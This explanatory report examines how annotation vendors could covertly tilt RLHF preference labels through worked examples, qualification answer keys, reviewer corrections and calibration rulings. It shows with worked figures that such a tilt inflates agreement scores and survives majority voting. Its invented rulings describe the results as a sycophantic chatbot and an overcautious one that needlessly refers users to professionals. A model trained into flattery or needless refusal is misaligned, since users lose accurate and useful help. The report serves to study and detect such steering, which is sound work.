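# How annotation vendors can shift AI training labels through onboarding, guideline interpretation and calibration sessions

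## How do annotation vendors turn written guidelines into labels?

Annotation vendors recruit, train and manage annotators, the people who label data for AI developers. Developers need human judgements of what their models write, such as which of two answers is better, whether a claim is true, or whether a reply flatters the user. The developer owns the written guidelines for these judgements, but the vendor often teaches them to the annotators and helps settle cases that the guidelines leave unclear.

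This work gives the vendor some influence over the labels, and therefore over the finished model. If a vendor's trainers resolve unclear cases in one direction (such as towards a political position or towards answers that please the user), most of their annotators can adopt the same lean even though each labels honestly. Such a lean is a shared tilt, and steering means producing one on purpose without the client's knowledge or consent.

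### Preference data and what they train

Most of the labels at issue are preference data, or records of which of two or more model answers an annotator judged better. Developers rely on them because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. An annotator typically rates the pair on a scale, such as 1 (A is much better) to 5 (B is much better), and engineers often reduce the rating to a plain "A beat B" before training. The winning answer only has to be judged better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

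Training then runs in two stages. Engineers first train a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer to a prompt a single number as a score. They adjust it until the answers that annotators preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. In the second stage, the chatbot answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm changes the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No human checks each new answer at this stage, so the scores depend on whatever pattern the reward model learned from the annotators' choices. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this procedure at OpenAI to teach a model to summarise Reddit posts, and released 64,832 human comparisons of summaries.

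### One comparison, from the client's rules to the delivered label

Suppose an annotator has to choose the better of two chatbot answers. The user has said they have decided to leave a steady job and put all their savings into a food truck, and has asked for a resignation letter. Answer A is a warm, well-written letter with a line wishing the user luck. Answer B is an equally usable letter, followed by two sentences advising the user to check their notice period and keep a few months' living costs in reserve.

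The vendor Mercor publishes a template, *Example RLHF guidelines*, under which annotators rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order. A helpful answer follows the instructions and helps to solve the task. An accurate answer does not mislead and includes all relevant information. A harmless answer poses no physical, mental or social harm.

One careful reader picks A because the user asked for a letter and B adds unrequested advice. Another picks B because the user is really trying to change livelihoods and the notice period is relevant to that. Neither has misread the rules. Harmlessness doesn't settle the choice, since it is unclear whether losing one's savings falls under physical, mental or social harm. The pair is therefore an ambiguous item, meaning a comparison on which careful annotators with only the written guidelines would disagree.

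Projects differ in how they get from such a pair to a label, but published descriptions allow a rough reconstruction.

According to Lambert, once the client and vendor have signed a contract, they start by agreeing on guidelines, often an intricate document with corner cases and priorities. The client makes the final decision on the text. It may also have a broader statement of how its models should behave, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI has placed that document in the public domain, and Mercor recommends it to its own clients as an example of a good style guide.

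Before production work, annotators go through onboarding, which consists of training, worked examples and tests. This adds training material to the guidelines, and the vendor may write it. Digital Today describes a project training guide separate from the work guidelines for "Project Stagecraft", in which 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers at the vendor Handshake AI wrote realistic work requests for OpenAI. Whoever writes the training material chooses the worked examples. If an answer is marked down for unrequested advice in one of them, new annotators will probably choose A in the food truck case, even though the guidelines haven't changed.

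The candidate then takes a qualification test, and whoever writes the answer key decides what counts as a mistake. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, lists two usual criteria for keeping annotators: how often they agree with each other and with experts. An annotator who has good reasons for choosing a different answer can fail on either criterion.

In production, annotators decide alone and often quickly. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces the Guardian's account of a rater on Google's Gemini whose limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of roughly 500 words each. This leaves little time to reason from first principles about what "helpful" means, and relying on a remembered example is faster.

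A reviewer, who can be a staff member or another annotator, may then check the label. Mercor suggests that reviewers grade against a rubric, which lists criteria and describes each grade. The reviewer can accept the work, reject it or send it back with comments. If reviewers send back several of an annotator's B choices, the annotator will learn to choose A.

When annotators keep disagreeing on an item, a team lead can bring it to a calibration session, a meeting in which annotators compare their labels on the same items and agree on a common interpretation. The session produces a ruling, a decision on how the guidelines apply to an unclear case, which annotators then follow as precedent. The group formally makes the decision, but in practice the person who runs the meeting picks the items and states the conclusion.

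The vendor finally delivers the labels, usually in weekly batches. Lambert sketches a six-week contract of about $500,000, with the first weeks spent on further calibration, and expects the client to throw out a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. The client can therefore correct problems along the way. But in the food truck case, the client receives only "A", plus the annotator's written reason if the guidelines require one, as Mercor's template does. The client doesn't learn about the discussion that made A the expected answer unless it has asked for an account of it or sat in.

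### Where the gaps get filled

Better drafting would remove some ambiguous items, but not all. In *Writing great instructions*, a guide to setting up annotation projects, the vendor Mercor warns that annotators will find ambiguities and edge cases that the author could not have thought of at the start. A client's goals can also conflict, and the author often leaves the reader to decide between them. In *How to Write Data Labeling/Annotation Guidelines*, Yan counted 19 places where Google's guidelines for search raters instruct them to use their judgement.

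Yan recommends asking more objective questions where possible, such as "Is this nudity?" instead of "Is this adult content?". Annotators will agree more on the narrower question, but their answers won't tell a client who cares about adult content in general which items belong in that broader category.

So a project's working rules build up in other records, several of which Mercor describes. A section of frequently asked questions holds the answers that annotators need most often. Tables of good and bad examples show what a criterion looks like in practice. The method Mercor sees used most is a spreadsheet it calls a "Clarification tracker". Annotators enter unclear cases directly or through a form, and the vendor's and client's leads discuss and answer them. In the food truck project, an entry might read "Does unrequested advice count against helpfulness?" The answer, perhaps a single line,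 would then apply to every similar pair in the project, whether it concerned resignation letters, diets or tattoos.

This formally gives the client a say in each ruling, but the client's actual influence depends on whether its lead reads the entries or leaves them to the vendor, and on whether the rulings reach the tracker at all. Mercor notes that project leads are usually tempted to leave clarifications in a Slack channel, and warns that newcomers then struggle to catch up. This habit also makes it hard for anyone else to reconstruct what annotators were following.

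Mercor also recommends numbering each version of the instructions and recording which version applied to each finished task. Without that record, a client may train on labels that follow an abandoned rule, or penalise annotators for work that was correct under the instructions at the time.

### How OpenAI trained its early annotators

In the two best-documented cases, both old by the standards of the field, the client did much of the teaching itself. For the summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues hired annotators through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling services, Scale and Lionbridge. They had reason to be strict, because annotators in an earlier OpenAI project had given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor.

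The researchers therefore began by comparing many summaries themselves and arguing over their disagreements with a small group of annotators before drafting instructions for the rest. New recruits went through paid training on a shared set of summaries, and on some items the website immediately showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Recruits who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers stayed on. The team then kept in touch with them through a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls about points of disagreement, and dismissed the weakest performers.

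The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance. The researchers told annotators that there was no firm rule for trading one quality against another, and that this skill was "something you'll pick up through practice and feedback on our website". Annotators therefore had to learn how to judge hard cases from the feedback rather than from the written instructions.

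This left room for disagreement. On one subset of comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Across the training data, annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time. Agreement among researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, and was about 95% on those they had discussed together. Discussion brought them to a common answer, but we can't tell from the 95% rate whether they would have chosen that answer on their own.

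Stiennon and colleagues also worried about "labeler drift", a gradual shift in the criteria that annotators apply. In most batches, they had annotators compare summaries from a fixed early model with summaries by the original posters. The rate at which annotators preferred each stayed roughly constant.

Two years later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to general requests and produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI and selected them on four criteria:

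- agreement with the researchers on which texts were sensitive
- agreement with the researchers on how to rank answers
- the quality of the candidates' own replies to delicate prompts
- the candidates' account of the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech

The first two screening tests had a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers' own labels. The annotators they selected agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Most training comparisons had only one annotator, to save money.

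The instructions changed during the project. While labelling the training data, annotators put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. An annotator who followed both versions faithfully could rank the same two answers in opposite orders. The later instructions include guidance on when a much more helpful but slightly less truthful answer may rank higher, but they still end with a direction to use one's best judgement.

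Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT reflected the preferences of both the annotators and the researchers, who wrote the instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. The model hedged too much on simple questions, and they suspected this was partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about uncertain claims. They called for more study of how different instructions change the labels and the model.

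### Practice in 2026

Human review of chatbot answers has since become a large operation. In September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported on leaked instruction guides and Slack channels from a project in which hundreds of contractors review real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of answers. The summary is itself a judgement. In the food truck case, a contractor who writes "wants a resignation letter" has partly decided which answer is better before reading either one.

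One guide describes the style of an excellent response as "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other internal documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, meaning less prone to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. The two aims are compatible, but "appropriately" doesn't define where warmth becomes flattery, so someone has to decide.

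Anthropic and Google, like OpenAI, use human reviewers. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Anthropic has confirmed human review for users who switch the setting on, and that Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

A second report, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), shows the layers between client and annotator more clearly. OpenAI projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom review the work of others. Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor. Under one set of instructions, reviewers who suspect that an annotator used AI must judge the overall pattern and not tell the annotator what gave it away. In related Slack channels, contractors post examples and ask each other "Is this AI?", and one contractor said the answer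 is usually yes. These exchanges concern cheating rather than the quality of an answer, but they show colleagues settling doubtful cases among themselves, in the kind of channel that Mercor advises against relying on.

Some labelling has moved from people to AI judges, which are language models that score answers by following a written rubric. Lambert wrote in 2026 that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Many teams new to the method skip human data because of the cost and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models. But Lambert still describes professional workforces as the source of the datasets for the most popular models. Mercor's contracts forbid its annotators from using language models to complete their work.

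## How could a vendor tilt the labels while every annotator stays honest?

### What counts as honest

Here, an honest annotator is one who sincerely applies the standard their trainers taught them, even if their own opinion differs. Many projects expect annotators to set their opinions aside. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) calls this role "extension", in which annotators judge each answer as they think the system's designers would, and the designers are free to overrule them. Its main example is InstructGPT. An Anthropic project from the same year as InstructGPT mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Teaching annotators a particular reading is part of a trainer's job on a project like InstructGPT, but it would have interfered with the data on the Anthropic project.

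A vendor's annotators may never meet the designers. Instead, trainers, reviewers and team leads tell them what the designers want. If a trainer passes on a reading of the guidelines that the designers would reject, the annotators who follow it are still honest, because they believe they are doing what the client asked.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes error, where an annotator doesn't follow the instructions, from ambiguity, where the instructions don't contain enough information to settle the label. Retraining or removing annotators can reduce errors, whereas ambiguity calls for better instructions. A vendor that wanted to steer the labels would supply the missing instructions itself, and an annotator who followed them would commit no error.

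### How many comparisons leave room for interpretation

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These figures leave out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

In samples of these pairs, 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases involved disagreement over answer length. Prompts that allowed more than one reading contributed to the disagreement in about a fifth of the cases from each dataset. Mistakes in the answers, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, contributed in 14% and 24% of cases, respectively. So most of the disagreement came from differences in taste or interpretation, and a ruling could settle much of it.

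Ouyang and colleagues report that 7.7% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model asked for opinionated content and 1.1% for a moral judgement. A vendor on a general-purpose project would therefore find few items on which to apply a political lean directly, but many more on which to favour a longer answer, a more cautious one or one that goes along with the user.

### Discretion before paid work begins

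A vendor can first tilt the labels during onboarding, by choosing the worked examples. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI project, the researchers chose the examples themselves and sent about 100 comparisons to the vendor, Scale AI, with the instructions. A vendor that chooses the examples also chooses what annotators will notice. Futurism describes a pair of examples in leaked guidelines from the vendor Surge AI. The chatbot should not answer "how do I break into an office building?", but it may explain in general terms how intruders avoid security and look for unsecured entrances. An annotator has to infer from such a pair how to handle a question about opening a locked shed, and a different pair would have suggested a different answer.

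The annotator would see nothing wrong, because every example in a slanted set of onboarding examples can have the correct label. The slant comes from which examples the trainer included. A client can ask for the training slides, but they show only the examples the trainer included, not the ones left out. Guideline wording can have a similar effect. Hansen and Søgaard (2021), in *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*, traced a bias in one dataset to the word "like" in its guidelines.

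Trainers also explain how to weigh the criteria against each other. Under InstructGPT's evaluation instructions, a much more helpful answer could be rated above one that was slightly more truthful or harmless, unless the task was in a "high stakes domain" such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice. An annotator needs to know what "much", "slightly" and "high stakes" mean in practice. In the food truck case, one trainer could reasonably treat putting all one's savings into a business as high stakes, which would favour the answer with the warnings, and another might not. Annotators expect such explanations because they can't apply conflicting criteria without them. A client comparing versions of the guidelines would see a change in the written order of criteria, but would have no record of a trainer's spoken emphasis unless someone recorded the session.

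The qualification test turns the trainer's reading into a condition of employment. *D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday value dilemmas, required candidates to have "no obvious value biases" and then to label 50 samples. They passed if their agreement with the experts' answers reached a Cohen's kappa of about 0.75. Kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

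A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

An invented test with the same length and threshold has two possible labels, each correct half the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so a candidate needs at least 44 matching answers out of 50. Forty of the items are clear and ten are ambiguous, and the answer key gives the more cautious answer for all ten. A careful candidate who gets every clear item right but consistently prefers the less cautious answer on the ambiguous ones scores 40 (a kappa of 0.6) and fails. A candidate who gets the clear items right but has no settled reading of the ambiguous ones, and splits them evenly between the two labels, scores 45 (a kappa of 0.8) and passes.

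Candidates who pass the qualification test have little reason to suspect the answer key, because they agreed with nearly all of it, and those who fail may learn only that they missed the threshold. Any evidence of a slant is in the key and in the failed candidates' answers, if the vendor keeps them. A guide from the makers of the annotation software Label Studio advises clients to ask vendors how they selected annotators, what share they rejected and what leads to removal from a project. A client can learn from the rejection rate how many people failed, but it would also need their answers to see whether they leaned the same way.

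### Discretion during paid work

Once production starts, annotators meet cases that the training didn't cover, and someone has to decide how to label them. HumanSignal, the company behind Label Studio, recommends a tie-break rule for subjective calls, "so borderline decisions resolve the same way". This is sensible advice for a client that wants consistent data, but it also means that a class of items on which annotators would have split evenly now all get the same label.

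Annotators often want such rulings. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two companies that labelled images, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. When a prospective client let a team in Buenos Aires devise its own categories for vehicles at a petrol station, the team worried about what the client expected. A reviewer said the team wasn't used to so much ambiguity. A lead who answers such questions makes the annotators' work easier.

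The same reviewer said that an annotator normally takes a question to a reviewer, who takes it to the team leader if necessary, then to quality assurance, and finally to a contact at the client. The client has the last word, but it only hears about questions that nobody below thought they could answer. A ruling made lower down may leave an entry in a tracker, a message in a chat channel, or no record.

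Reviewers teach the ruling to people who missed it by correcting their labels. The reviewer in Buenos Aires recalled being certain of her interpretation on one project until the client corrected her. She concluded that she "had been wrong all along", not that she and the client disagreed. A correction from a vendor's reviewer can have the same effect. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that annotators tend to agree with reviewers' labels.

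Money may add to the effect. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a framework for documenting annotation projects, cites a finding that 94% of crowdworkers had done work that was rejected or unpaid. A vendor's salaried staff are less exposed to this risk, but they also have reason to avoid having work returned. A log of returned items can be fairly informative because it records each label before and after correction. It will show whether reviewers send back blunt answers far more often than flattering ones.

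Whoever leads the calibration sessions holds all of these powers. The Learning Agency's *Designing a Rigorous Data Annotation Pipeline* recommends appointing two "master coders" whose consensus becomes the answer key. They also have the final say on what the rubric means and train everyone else. This is efficient, and the agency intends it to make the data more rigorous, but if both master coders share a bias, no one else on the project has the authority to correct it.

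Participants usually have good reasons to welcome a session. The founder of the Sofia company told Miceli and colleagues that labelling problems come less from laziness than from different interpretations, and that "alignment meetings" fix them. Sometimes agreement is also scored. In *The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives* (2024), a research competition on labelling bias in news posts, teams wrote their own guidelines, and the organisers advised them to plan calibration sessions. Half of each team's guidelines score depended on how well its annotators agreed, so a team could earn that half with any reading of "bias" that its members shared.

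Even a project that leaves interpretation to its annotators may need somewhere to discuss hard cases. Coyne notes that the Anthropic researchers kept a Slack channel for this, and argues that it diluted the annotators' judgements with the researchers' own, though perhaps unavoidably. Minutes of such discussions would record who proposed each conclusion and who objected. Miceli and colleagues found that the companies left annotation steps largely undocumented, and Harvey and colleagues report that many decisions in published annotation research are undocumented too.

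### Conversion and selection

A vendor can tilt its labels in a shared direction by changing how annotators read the guidelines (conversion) or by changing who the annotators are (selection).

A trainer can most easily convert annotators who have no firm view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of research in psychology and polling to argue that people often construct a preference when asked for one, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. They add that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A trainer who says that helpful answers are supportive ones only has to make that consideration come to mind first, rather than argue anyone out of a conviction. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably do have stable preferences when one answer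 is clearly better, so conversion should be harder in those cases.

An interpretation that annotators have been taught can soon seem obvious to them. On one project in Sofia, the client's instructions told annotators to sort photographed faces into seven ethnic categories, including "Caucasian", "Korean" and "Latino", and into age bands such as 16 to 65. Miceli and colleagues repeatedly asked how anyone could tell which category a face belonged in. The question surprised the annotator managing the project, who said that everything was clear. Nobody on the team had come to him with questions.

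A vendor can tilt the labels by selecting which annotators do the work, without anyone changing their mind. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, outside annotators could start live work only if they agreed closely enough with expert labels. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, quotes Meta's account of testing annotators for Llama 2 on their "alignment with our sensitive topics guidelines". It adds that the tests may not have applied to the people who supplied preference data. After the test, selection can continue through dismissals and resignations. An annotator whose labels are repeatedly sent back may look for other work.

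Even a filter with no political content can change the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. They were testing data quality, not simulating a vendor, but the result shows how much the labels can depend on which annotators remain.

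InstructGPT offers some evidence in the other direction. Annotators who came from the same vendors but had taken no screening test preferred its answers to those of the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened annotators did, so screening doesn't necessarily change which model annotators prefer overall. However, the two models differed greatly in quality, and screening should matter most when two answers are about equally good.

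One answer key can cause both selection and conversion, since the people it doesn't exclude may learn from it, but the two leave different evidence. After conversion, a person labels differently than they did before training. Selection doesn't change how anyone labels, but the people who stayed label differently from those who left.

Neither process is improper in itself. Coyne says that selecting annotators for agreement, calibrating them with worked examples and overriding them when they deviate all remove their independence. That matters if a developer claims that its annotators speak for the public, but these methods are suitable if the annotators' job is to extend the client's judgement. A vendor loyal to the client and a vendor steering the labels could use identical procedures and differ only in whose interpretation of the guidelines the annotators learned.

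### Three invented rulings

Suppose a client's guidelines call for answers that are helpful, accurate, harmless and "fair on contested topics". Annotators ask about three unclear cases, and the vendor's lead answers them.

In the political case, the lead decides when a fair answer can reach a conclusion. The lead rules that answers on rent control must give both sides, because the policy involves a choice between tenants' security and other goals. Answers on whether immigration raises crime may simply report the research, because the question is factual. If most research is unfavourable to rent control and finds no rise in crime from immigration, an answer can report the finding that suits the left on its own but must add a counterargument to the finding that suits the right.

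Each half of the ruling is reasonable on its own. But the lead could have said that rent control is a factual question for economists and that immigration involves a choice about values, and the labels would have leaned right. An annotator who handles only housing questions sees a request for balance and has no reason to object.

The second case ranks caution above usefulness. A user asks how to replace a light switch. One answer gives the steps, starting with turning off the power at the fuse box, and the other gives some general information and recommends an electrician. The lead rules that if a mistake could injure someone, annotators should prefer the answer that refers the user to a professional. The ruling is easy to defend, since an electric shock is worse than losing an afternoon, but it also covers cooking, lifting weights and pruning a tree, because people can injure themselves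 doing those too. If annotators apply it as written, the chatbot will learn to send people to professionals for things they could safely do themselves.

The sycophantic ruling comes from the food truck case. The user has already decided to leave the job, so the lead writes "respect the user's perspective" and tells annotators to choose the letter without the warnings. Adults are entitled to make their own decisions, and many people dislike unrequested advice. But "perspective" also covers opinions and factual beliefs. An annotator may next apply the ruling to a user who thinks their weak short story is ready to publish, and then to one who is wrong about what a contract says. The ruling then favours agreement over accuracy, although the lead may only have wanted less unrequested advice.

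The rulings on caution and on the user's perspective also conflict. Losing all one's savings is arguably a harm, so the general idea behind the caution ruling favours the letter with the warnings. Someone has to decide which comes first, and that decision is another ruling. A vendor could favour caution when users ask about wiring and defer to users when they ask about their own plans, and have a respectable reason each time.

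### How small rulings add up

A few rulings can matter in a large project. In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 comparisons, 600 have two answers that are about equally good, but one goes along with the user and the other pushes back. Without any rulings, annotators split evenly and choose the agreeable answer 300 times.

Now suppose that the lead issues four rulings over two months, each covering 100 of these items. The rulings concern life decisions, creative work, tone with upset users and correcting small mistakes. On the items they cover, the share of annotators choosing the agreeable answer rises from 50% to 90%. That adds 160 agreeable choices, for a total of 460 out of 600. Changing only 1.6% of the labels in the batch has therefore raised the share of agreeable choices on these 600 items from 50% to 77%.

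No one had to announce this tilt. The annotators learned four rules, each for a different kind of request, and no rule required them to flatter people. Someone would have to compare the rules to notice that they all favour the same kind of answer.

The questions a lead leaves open also affect the labels. If annotators get rulings only on cases where bluntness seems unkind, they will keep disagreeing about cases where kindness seems misleading. Their labels on the open cases will roughly cancel out, while their labels on the settled cases will all lean in the same direction. A client who reads every ruling and finds each one fair could still miss this tilt.

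A run of rulings in one direction isn't proof of steering, because the same few people usually make the rulings and bring the same outlook to each, so the rulings may not be independent. If eight rulings were independent and each equally likely to favour either side, all eight would favour the same side less than 1% of the time. A lead who sincerely dislikes chatbots that lecture could write all four rulings above in good faith. The rulings would share a tilt, but that wouldn't be steering, because the lead didn't intend it.

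### What steering requires and what limits it

To steer labels, a vendor first needs ambiguous items. If one answer is plainly false or ignores the request, a ruling in its favour would contradict the written guidelines. Annotators could object to that contradiction, and a client who looked at the item would see the problem. Still, there seem to be plenty of ambiguous items, judging by Zhang and colleagues' figures.

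The vendor also needs trainers and reviewers who stay long enough to apply the same reading of the guidelines consistently. If leads change often and rule differently, their biases will partly cancel out and annotators will notice the contradictions. If rulings are kept in a tracker, annotators can follow them after the person who made them leaves, but the client also has a record to inspect.

The third requirement is a client that doesn't read the rulings. An intern at the Sofia company thought clients preferred vendors that didn't ask too many questions, at least about ethics. Annotators can't easily make up for a client's inattention if they don't know what the labels are for. The manager of the company's project on damaged cars didn't know the purpose of the annotations. Mercor advises clients to tell annotators a project's objectives and how the data will be used, which would give annotators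 some basis for questioning a ruling that didn't fit those aims.

Vendors also have a commercial reason not to steer. Staff at both companies defined quality as doing what the client expects, and the Buenos Aires team tried hard to guess what its prospective client would value. Miceli and colleagues describe power flowing from clients down to annotators, and they didn't find a vendor with an agenda of its own. They studied image labelling in 2019, not judgements of chatbot answers. Their evidence shows that annotators tend to accept interpretations from above, but it gives no reason to think that vendors commonly abuse this.

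Objections from annotators can limit the tilt, but not reliably. *CrowdWorkSheets* reports that workers often regard the people who set a task as better informed, and that on some platforms those people can block workers who offer feedback. An annotator who does object to a ruling has a weak case if the ruling is defensible on its own. The strongest objection would be to the pattern across rulings, which most annotators can't see.

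Leaks are more likely on large projects. Cox obtained material from OpenAI projects with thousands of contractors, and the Surge AI guidelines also reached the press. A vendor has to assume that anything it writes for a workforce of that size could become public. This should deter openly partisan instructions, but it is less likely to deter the ruling on rent control, which would look harmless in a newspaper unless the ruling on immigration appeared next to it.

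A client can also label some items itself and compare its labels with the vendor's. In OpenAI's 2019 project, the researchers agreed with Scale's annotators only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, where guessing would have given 25%. There is no sign that anyone was steering the labels. The tasks were subjective, and even people who understood them similarly often disagreed. A client can see from such low agreement that the readings differ, but not why, so a deliberate lean could go unnoticed among the ordinary disagreements.

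The check also has to be independent of the vendor. The researchers on that project called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same annotators who had supplied its training data, because a good score would show only that the model had learned to produce what those annotators prefer. A client that uses the vendor's answer key for its spot check has a similar problem, because a key that contains the tilt will mark tilted labels as correct. Harvey and colleagues' interviewees warned that an unrepresentative answer key will systematically miss problems. According to Miceli and colleagues, some large companies send the same data to several vendors and compare the results so that they don't rely on one vendor's interpretation. This costs more, and it won't reveal a tilt that all the vendors share.

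## Why does high agreement not reveal a shared tilt?

Clients usually can't check labels against correct answers, because they wouldn't need annotators if they already had those answers. Many look instead at inter-annotator agreement, or how often annotators give the same label to the same item. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers about their annotation projects, and they report that teams often treat agreement as a substitute for the truth. But a shared tilt also makes annotators agree more often, so a client that relies on agreement can mistake the tilt for better quality.

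### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items that two annotators label the same way. It can mislead when one label is much more common than the others. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives the example of a task in which 95% of items belong to one category. Two annotators who labelled at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of items, so 90% agreement would be slightly worse than chance.

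Cohen's kappa, the measure that D2VBench used in its qualification test, corrects for this. Researchers estimate chance agreement from how often each annotator uses each label. For *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of cues in news articles that can bias readers, two annotators searched 50 articles for the bandwagon effect. One marked three articles and the other marked four. They agreed on 45 of the 50, but mostly that the cue was absent, so chance agreement was high and kappa was low:

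κ = (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) = 0.23

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. Observed disagreement is 0.40 and chance would produce about 0.44, so alpha is only 0.095. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. It can also count two close ratings as a smaller disagreement than two distant ones, which suits preference data with ratings from 1 to 5. With two annotators, two labels and no missing data, alpha and kappa are nearly the same.

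There is no settled rule for how high these figures should be, and Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art". *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) uses a well-known scale from 1977, on which a kappa of about 0.4 to 0.6 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". Many language researchers follow a stricter convention, in which values above 0.8 are good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow only tentative conclusions.

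All these measures test whether different annotators would produce the same labels (reliability), not whether the labels measure what the client intended (validity). Artstein and Poesio consider reliability a precondition for validity, but they warn that two witnesses who share a prejudice can agree and both be wrong. Harvey and colleagues point out that annotators can misinterpret a concept or follow ambiguous instructions in the same way. They add that agreement may not be meaningful for preference judgements.

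### A ruling that looks like better quality

Suppose two annotators label the same 1,000 comparisons. In 700 of them, one answer is clearly better, and each annotator independently picks it 95% of the time. The other 300 are ambiguous, and each annotator is equally likely to pick either answer.

On a clear item, the annotators agree if both are right (0.95 × 0.95) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.05), which adds up to 90.5%. On an ambiguous item, they agree half the time. Their overall agreement is therefore:

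0.7 × 0.905 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78.4%

The annotators record "A is better" or "B is better", and the better answer is equally likely to be in either position, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is (0.784 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.57.

The vendor's lead then issues a ruling on the ambiguous items that favours one kind of answer, such as the one that goes along with the user. Each annotator now picks the favoured answer 90% of the time. They agree on 82% of ambiguous items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) instead of 50%, while nothing changes on the clear ones:

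0.7 × 0.905 + 0.3 × 0.82 = 88.0%

Kappa rises to 0.76, which moves agreement from "moderate" to "substantial". A client that required a kappa of at least 0.67 would have rejected the first batch and accepted the second. Yet neither annotator has improved at recognising the better answer on clear items. On the ambiguous items, the labels now suggest a strong preference where careful readers of the guidelines would have had none.

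Training the annotators to make no mistakes on clear items would be a real improvement. If the vendor had done that and left the ambiguous items alone, agreement would have risen to 85.0% and kappa to 0.70. In this example, one ruling raises agreement more than eliminating every mistake would. A client that chooses or pays vendors by their agreement figures therefore gives them a reason to settle ambiguous items quickly, even if nobody wants to steer the labels.

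Kappa's correction for chance doesn't remove the effect, because the favoured answer appears as A about as often as it appears as B. If the client picked out the 300 ambiguous items and recorded each choice as "agreeable" or "blunt", chance agreement on those items would also be 82%, and kappa would be zero. But to do this, the client would already have to know which items were ambiguous and which kind of answer the ruling favoured.

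### What a majority vote does to the tilt

Many projects collect several labels for each item and keep the most common one. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) reports that most researchers use between one and five raters per item.

Majority voting works well on the clear items. A single annotator is right 95% of the time, but a majority of five is right 99.9% of the time, because three annotators seldom make a mistake on the same item. Before the ruling, the majority is equally likely to choose either answer on an ambiguous item, so about 150 of the 300 final labels go each way. After the ruling, the majority picks the favoured answer on 99.1% of ambiguous items, or about 297 out of 300, because voting removes the remaining dissent in the same way that it removes mistakes.

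A weaker lean has a smaller effect on agreement, but can still have a large effect on the final labels:

| Chance that each annotator picks the favoured answer on an ambiguous item | Agreement between two annotators on all 1,000 items | Kappa | Ambiguous items on which a majority of five picks the favoured answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78.4% | 0.57 | 50.0% |
| 60% | 79.0% | 0.58 | 68.3% |
| 70% | 80.8% | 0.62 | 83.7% |
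| 90% | 88.0% | 0.76 | 99.1% |

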